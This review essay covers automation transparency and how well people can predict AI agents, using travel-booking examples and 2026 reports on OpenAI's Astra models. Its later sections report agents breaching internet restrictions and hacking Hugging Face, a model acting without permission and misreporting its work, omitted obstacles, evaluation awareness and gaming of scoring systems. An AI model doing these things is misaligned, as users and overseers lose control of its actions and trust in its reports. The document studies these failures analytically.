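*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) combined results statistically. According to Pharmer and colleagues, it found that transparency had a large effect on accuracy and a medium effect on speed, made people depend on automation more, and improved their situation awareness. By convention, a large effect is about 0.8 standard deviations and a medium one about 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the more transparent system would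 then be more accurate than 79 percent of those without it, and faster than 69 percent. But the analysis counted raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about algorithms as forms of transparency, so its averages don't show the effect of forecasts alone.

In a second meta-analysis, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies but could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This doesn't prove that there is no benefit, because when a small number of studies disagree, the average can be too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The two analyses may also have reached different conclusions because they included different experiments and measures.

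Newer trials have tested whether users should choose how much detail they see, and which users benefit from more. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that letting people choose the level of detail did not make them more accurate than giving them a fixed level. Participants chose the higher level on 41 percent of missions, mostly those they thought were harder. More detail made decisions faster in this experiment but not more accurate, although it did improve accuracy when the researchers pooled the results with those of their earlier work. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), more detail improved accuracy only for people who were better at controlling their attention. If this result holds up, accuracy could improve on average even though many users get no benefit from the extra detail.

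### What the forecast itself contributes

In all 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, each display level added information to the one below, so people who saw a forecast had usually seen reasons too. It is therefore hard to attribute any improvement over a basic display to the forecast. Comparing the top two levels is more useful, but researchers put different information in the top level.

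| Study | What the upper levels added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Uncertainty | No reliable further gain in hits |
| Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) | Predicted use of resources, then uncertainty | Better situation awareness with reasons and predictions, but not once uncertainty was added |
| Stowers and colleagues (2016) | Projected success of each plan, then uncertainty | Most hits at the top level, but without reported statistics |
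| Wright and colleagues (2015) | Effect of each route on total resources | Worse performance with the additional information |
| Guznov and colleagues (2020) | What each of a robot's turns would achieve | No difference in situation awareness |

The study by Selkowitz and colleagues is the most relevant to foresight because it used the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) while people watched a robotic squad member deal with obstacles. Small red blocks showed the robot's predicted resource losses. However, Bhaskara attributes the improvement to showing the robot's reasons and predictions together.

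Guznov and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of stating a projected outcome. Their robot reported what it detected and which way it was turning. In one condition, the only change to the message was an added statement that the turn was to avoid a collision. The addition made no difference to situation awareness, but most people could have guessed why a robot turns away from an obstacle, and a forecast can help only if it contains something the user hasn't already worked out.

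A better experiment would use four displays: the proposed action alone, the action with reasons, the action with its projected outcome, and all three. If *S* is the average score with each display, the forecast's contribution without reasons is

*S*(action + outcome) − *S*(action),

and its contribution with reasons is

*S*(action + reasons + outcome) − *S*(action + reasons).

Cumulative designs measure only how much a forecast helps users who already know the system's reasons, which could be less than it helps users who don't. If a driver knows that her car is passing a truck, a forecast that it will move back adds little, but the same forecast might help her a great deal if she didn't know the reason. Chen and colleagues thought that a display with only the action and its outcome might be enough under time pressure, but none of the experiments in the review tested that display separately.

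None of this isolates the effect of showing the next action, which would require hiding the action from one group. Experiments on drones by T. Chen, Campbell and colleagues (2014 and 2015) used displays that could show each drone's flight path. Situation awareness improved and workload fell. But the displays combined past, present and projected paths, and other information about the drones' capabilities may also have contributed.

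In Cohen and colleagues' robot videos, announcing the next action helped people predict it. But Dragan and colleagues' tea experiment showed that better prediction doesn't always mean better performance.

### The costs of showing more

A detailed forecast could make wrong advice more persuasive. In one study in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, airline pilots checked proposed diversions less when the planning software was more transparent. However, none of the reviewed studies that measured the accuracy of people's decisions about proposals found that greater transparency reduced it. Less checking can also be efficient if the display already shows what the user needs to know.

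Whether a display that increases acceptance of both right and wrong advice is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a system makes 900 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones, and the display raises acceptance of right advice by 6 percentage points and of wrong advice by 3. Users will accept 54 more good recommendations and 3 more bad ones. The display does more harm than good if accepting a bad recommendation is over 18 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. That is unlikely if a good plan saves a lot of fuel and a bad one wastes a little, but quite possible if a bad plan could sink a ship.

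Clutter is a more practical problem, and it depends heavily on design. Participants in Guznov and colleagues' study reported more workload, apparently because they had more text to read. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, workload fell and decisions took 25 percent less time, which the researchers attribute to their use of graphs and symbols. Other studies have found slower decisions, so a designer can't assume that extra information will save as much time as it takes to absorb.

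Uncertainty may be the hardest part of a forecast to present. Stowers and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, found that showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable even as performance improved. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report that it did not increase trust further. This is not necessarily a drawback, since people should be a little more careful when a forecast is uncertain.

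Forecasts can also be wrong. A user who relies on a wrong forecast may stop watching for other possibilities and do worse than she would have with no forecast. But a specific forecast also gives her something to check. If the display shows that the car will return to the right-hand lane after passing a truck, and the car stays on the left, she knows immediately that either the plan has changed or something is wrong. Without the forecast, she might not notice until the car missed her exit. This helps only if she compares the forecast with what the car does, and people make such comparisons less when a system has a good record.

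### Routine operation and failure

In routine operation, the main benefit of transparency is that people reject good advice less often. There is weaker evidence that it helps them notice when the automation fails and do something else. Sargent and colleagues' meta-analysis, which covered both conditions, was favourable overall. But the extra detail in Gegoff and colleagues' study did not make people better at rejecting wrong advice. In Pharmer and colleagues' second experiment, people who saw the confidence figure followed wrong advice on 60.6 percent of trials, compared with 51.3 percent for those who did not see it. The difference was not significant, but the Bayes factor of 0.45 is too weak to rule out a real effect.

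The control-room studies suggest that where information appears matters when something goes wrong. Operators noticed more deviations when indicators of the automation's activity appeared beside the equipment than when they appeared on separate displays. When the indicators are beside a pump, operators can see at a glance both what the automation is doing and whether the pump is responding.

Failures were also far more common in these experiments than in most working systems. The recommended plan was wrong on three missions in eight for Mercado and colleagues' participants, and the second navigation aid was wrong on one turn in four. Participants knew the aid was imperfect, and feedback after each trial reminded them. A pilot or driver may go months without seeing a forecast fail. If people check less as reliability rises, as the results at 65 and 90 percent suggest, a display that helped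 students catch frequent errors may help much less when someone faces their first error in a year.

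## How well can people predict AI agents that learn and make their own plans?

Few studies have asked users to predict what an AI agent will do next, though experiments show that people misjudge which questions a language model will answer correctly. Users can make an agent more predictable by reviewing its plan or restricting what it can do, but the agent may depart from the plan, and the restrictions may have gaps.

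A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser, and let it choose one action after another until a task is done. Suppose an office manager tells an agent to "sort out the team's trip to Madrid in May". She hasn't said how to do it, so the agent has to make its own plan.

### When an agent adapts to its user

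Klein and colleagues warned that more adaptable agents might be less predictable. They observed that people readily hand tasks to simple machines that always respond in the same way, but are usually reluctant to trust complex agents as much. They also expected trouble when a person and a system both adapt. If a system keeps adjusting to its operator's working style, the operator may hesitate to change her own habits because she can't tell how the system will respond.

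Their warning described a possibility, not an experimental result, and it doesn't hold for every user. If the travel agent has saved a note that the manager likes morning flights, she may find its choices easier to predict. A colleague who borrows the agent and gets a 6 a.m. departure will be surprised, and so will the manager if she has forgotten the note.

Most language-model agents adapt mainly through saved notes and files and through developer updates, rather than by retraining themselves after each conversation. The notes alone can make prediction much harder. Ten saved yes-or-no preferences have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, and the same request could lead to a different action under each. By the display condition for simpler machines, the manager needs to see only the preferences that would change the agent's next action.

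### Loose goals, uneven abilities and soft limits

Each of the usual grounds for prediction is less reliable with agents like this. The manager's goal is clear to her, but "sort out" could mean comparing flights, reserving seats or paying for everything. A person in her office would know that she wants to see the hotel first, but the agent has only her words, its notes and whatever it finds. Two sensible readings of her request can therefore lead to very different actions.

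An AI agent's abilities are uneven. It might compare forty fares correctly and then choose the wrong month on an airline's calendar. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that models that could solve hard problems still failed some that people considered easy. Newer versions also gave more wrong answers where older ones had avoided answering. These models are now old, but the finding explains why a user can't assume that an agent that can do a hard task can also do every easier one.

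Published scores help users only a little in predicting what an agent will do. OpenAI changed some of the figures for its GPT-6 Astra model between the first and final versions of its launch announcement, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). A spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the saved version of the model, the software around it and the run. A user would find that much variation hard to notice. If an agent's success rate rose from 80 to 83 percent, she would see only one or two more successes in fifty tasks, and she would care far more about which tasks it fails.

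Limits are less dependable when they exist only as instructions. If the manager writes "ask me before you pay", her sentence becomes part of the model's input, and the model usually follows it. But unless the developer adds a rule to the software, nothing enforces her instruction the way the hospital robot's control software enforced its tilt limit.

Updates can make an agent's past behaviour a less reliable guide to what it will do next. A manager who has used an agent for six months may know that it has always stopped at the payment page. If the developer then replaces the model, the agent may no longer stop there, even though the product's name and screen look the same.

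### Testing people's predictions

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise from a model's successes and failures. Participants were told whether one question had been answered correctly, then judged how likely a correct answer to another question was. The researchers collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 tasks. People generalised consistently enough that software could learn to predict their judgements, but the models' successes did not always follow the same pattern.

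As a result, a more capable model could do worse on the questions people chose to give it, especially when mistakes were costly. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user delegates a task only when she feels very sure that the model will succeed:

| Model | Correct if given all 100 tasks | Tasks she delegates | Correct among those | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
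| Stronger | 85 | 80 | 70 | 10 |

The stronger model is better overall, but its impressive successes have made the user too confident in it. If she gains 1 unit from each correct result and loses *c* units from each mistake, the weaker model's 19 correct results and one mistake are worth 19 − *c* to her, while the stronger model's 70 correct results and 10 mistakes are worth 70 − 10*c*. She is better off with the weaker model if a mistake loses her more than about 5.7 times what a correct result gains her. A mistake in a draft email probably does less harm than that, but a mistake in booking a non-refundable flight might do more.

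Vafa and colleagues studied models that developers have since replaced several times, so the results don't show how large the mismatch is now. The mechanism could persist in better models because it depends on the gap between what users expect of a model and how well it performs.

An AI model's explanation of one answer might help people predict its other answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could use such an explanation to infer the model's answer to an altered question. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Explanations from models such as GPT-4 often led to wrong inferences, and those that sounded more plausible were no better for prediction.

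Later results are more encouraging. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from yes-or-no answers to longer text. Explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise altered news stories, but there was much more room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 more recent models with about 7,000 altered questions. It measured how much of the possible improvement in prediction an explanation delivered:

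(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rose from 70 to 76 percent, for example, the gain would be 0.06 / 0.30, or 20 percent. The models' gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, although between 5 and 15 percent of their explanations were seriously misleading. But other language models made these predictions, so the study shows that the explanations contain useful information but doesn't show that a busy person would find it.

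All of this work is about predicting answers, but an agent's user has to predict a series of actions, each of which depends on the result of the one before. A user might correctly expect a travel-booking agent to find a good fare but not foresee that it will create an account with a new airline to get it.

### Forecasts made by software

In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Zhou, Moreno-Casares and colleagues proposed a research programme on predicting how AI systems will perform and whether they will be safe. They argue that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. They describe predictions made by a person, by the AI system itself or by a separate program trained on the system's past results. These predictions can cover one task, one model or a population of systems and users.

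This is a broader meaning of predictability than a user's own foresight. A program could forecast that the agent has a 92 percent chance of arranging the Madrid trip successfully, while the manager has no idea what it will do first. The forecast could still help her decide whether to use it. If success saves her 10 minutes and failure costs her 90, delegating pays off on average when *p*, the probability of success, satisfies

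10*p* > 90(1 − *p*),

which means above 90 percent. The forecast has to reach her before she delegates, and it has to be well calibrated for trips like hers. It also depends on what the program counts as success. A trip with the right dates and a hotel two hours from the conference might pass.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict an AI model's performance that also partly explains it. The method rates tasks on 18 scales for demands such as reasoning and specialist knowledge, then estimates how much of each demand a model can handle. The researchers applied it to 15 language models and 63 tasks. Predictions from these ratings were more accurate than those of less interpretable programs, especially on unfamiliar tasks. In principle, a manager could see from such a profile that her task demands more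 planning than the agent can handle. She would then be making part of the forecast herself, but she would need a version with far fewer than 18 scales.

Developers forecast misbehaviour as well as success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating the model's deployment on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. Such forecasts can help a company decide whether to release a model or monitor it more closely. They are less useful to an individual user, because an estimated rate across thousands of coding tasks doesn't show which task her agent will misbehave on.

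### Showing the plan first

An agent can also write out its plan and let the user change it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft Research system that does this for tasks involving websites, files and code. The user and the agent first edit a list of steps together. As the agent carries out the steps, the user can watch, interrupt or take over the browser. The agent asks for approval before taking actions that could be hard to undo.

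For Madrid, the list might read: find flights, compare hotels near the conference, check the budget, book. The manager can see that the agent has interpreted "sort out" as permission to pay. She can delete the last step before the agent acts, which is much easier than cancelling six tickets.

The researchers tested the system partly with a simulated user, a second language model with extra information about each task. On a set of general assistant tasks, accuracy rose from 30.3 percent when the agent worked alone to 51.9 percent with this help, although the agent asked for help on only 10 percent of tasks. This is good evidence that a little well-placed information can improve results, but weak evidence about how well people can predict the agent, because the simulated user was software and the score counted correct answers. A separate study with twelve people examined how they used the interface,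 but it was too small to establish how well plans help people predict actions.

People who read an agent's plan may still miss its faults. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The researchers varied how involved participants were in planning and in carrying out the plan. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people were involved where necessary, but participants also readily trusted plausible plans that were wrong. To catch a wrong account number, the manager would have to compare it with the invoice, and a tidy list of steps gives her no particular reason to do that.

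Agents may not follow the plans they show. If an agent carries out each step as described 95 percent of the time, and departures are independent, it would complete a ten-step plan exactly as shown only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Some of those departures would be improvements, such as finding another hotel when the chosen one is full. Klein and colleagues wanted planning to remain tentative and open to negotiation for this sort of reason.

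Users need to know when an agent has changed its plan. Klein and colleagues give the example of a driver rushing someone to hospital, who switches on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal driving. An agent could similarly pause and mark the step it is about to replace. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend arranging displays so that unexpected events form visibly different patterns from expected ones. A display would not meet this recommendation if a completed step looked the same whether the agent followed the plan or improvised.

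Plans also leave out details. A step like "Book hotel" doesn't show which card the agent will use, or that it will send six passport numbers to a website. A plan that listed every click would be more complete, but hardly anyone would read it.

### Restricting what an agent can do

Klein and colleagues discuss using policies to limit an agent's actions without changing its code. They say this makes its behaviour more predictable "with respect to the actions controlled by policy". People can also change a policy while the agent is running to correct an agent that is performing poorly.

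If the manager gives the agent a payment card with a limit of €300, she can predict that it won't spend €2,000 on that card, but not which hotel it will choose. The limit reliably rules out some outcomes, which may be more useful to a cautious user than a good guess about what the agent will do. She doesn't have to understand the model to make this prediction, and it should still hold after the model is updated.

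An enforced permission has to cover every route to the forbidden result. Blocking payments doesn't stop an agent from emailing a travel company and agreeing to pay later. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes two failures at OpenAI in 2026. Hundreds of internal agents on a cybersecurity test ended up hacking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. New monitoring flagged the second incident within 15 minutes, and OpenAI paused training on its most capable models.

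OpenAI resumed training after it had cut off those models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A blunt restriction can be easier to reason about than a detailed one, because a model with no connection has no list of permitted sites to get around. But cutting off access also rules out useful work, such as an AI travel agent booking a flight.

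Many products ask the user to approve risky actions one at a time. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of such requests. Most of the requests may be harmless, so this doesn't prove that users approve them without reading. But someone who has already approved forty requests in a morning is unlikely to read the next one closely. Asking only before the agent spends money or deletes files would give users a better chance of noticing a request that matters.

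### The model that OpenAI held back

Permissions matter partly because agents don't reliably stay within the task they were given. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that the model did not reliably do so. It was due in October and expected to appear in ChatGPT and Codex, according to a Reuters story published by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

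The new model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It would go ahead without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done.

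Both faults would make the travel agent harder to predict. The manager might ask for a list of hotels and find that the agent had booked one. If it then described its work inaccurately, she would misunderstand how it behaves, and her next prediction would be worse.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a model's tendency to give up too easily at an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. An agent that stops whenever a website requires a login is easy to predict but not very useful. An agent that looks for another way in will finish more tasks, but it will sometimes use methods its user would have forbidden.

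The news reports give no rates, so it is hard to judge how serious the regression was. Testing also worked fairly well in this case, since OpenAI found the problem before the public used the model. But the case shows that people can't count on a new version to behave as well as the last one, even when the same company builds both and the new version is more capable.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after the cancellation. The company told Bloomberg that the new model's documents and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a more mixed summary from OpenAI's safety report. According to the summary, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what people want, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting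 on its work. Such omissions matter to anyone deciding whether to give it a similar task again.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when it is being tested. If a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, its test results are a worse basis for prediction, whether a person or a program makes the forecast.

### Will better models be easier to predict?

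A more capable agent may interpret a vague request as a sensible colleague would. If so, its user can usually predict what it will do by considering what such a colleague would do, without having to learn many rules. Dennett's chess player similarly predicted a strong program's moves by looking for the best move.

OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* that the original GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. One test examined whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its intended target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in its released version, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The company concludes that users can delegate with more confidence.

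Before such a test, a person predicting whether the older model would exceed its scope could hardly have done better than chance. A prediction that the newer model would stay within its scope would have been right every time. But the newer model's true failure rate could still be above zero. By a common rule of thumb, if a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, or 3 percent after a hundred trials. Even at a rate of 1 percent, an agent that handled a hundred comparable tasks would have a 63 percent chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

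Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, found large differences between developers in how often their models exploited gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 percent of the time across 25 scenarios, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8 percent of the time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Astra's low rate is encouraging, but users can't assume that every recent model has a similar one. The test also didn't ask people to predict what the models would do, and its results don't measure predictability, because a model that always cheated would be as easy to predict as one that never did.

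David Woods, whose work with Sarter on cockpits helped start this field, is much less hopeful. In his slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025), he argues that software agents will misbehave as people delegate more authority to them, and that greater capability makes the consequences larger. He builds on the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine can't tell whether its model of the world matches the real one, so it may act correctly for a situation that doesn't exist. For example, the travel agent could book a perfect trip for the wrong Madrid conference.

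Woods's main evidence is a 2025 reanalysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Automated systems sometimes overruled crews, masked one another's faults or changed configuration without clearly indicating it. Several AI agents working together could plausibly cause the same problems. However, the reanalysis covers only cases where something went wrong, and language models weren't flying the aircraft, so it can't show how often AI agents will surprise people or whether newer agents will do so less often.

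The hopeful view and Woods's could both be right. Suppose a better agent misbehaves on 1 percent of tasks instead of 5 percent, but its users trust it with work where a mistake does 10 units of harm instead of 1. Expected harm per task doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 units, even though the agent has become easier to predict.

Woods wants designers to build "What's Next" diagrams, which would show what each of several agents is about to do. Unlike a plan written at the start, these diagrams would have to change whenever the situation did. He says that custom examples exist but that there are no tools yet for building them at scale.
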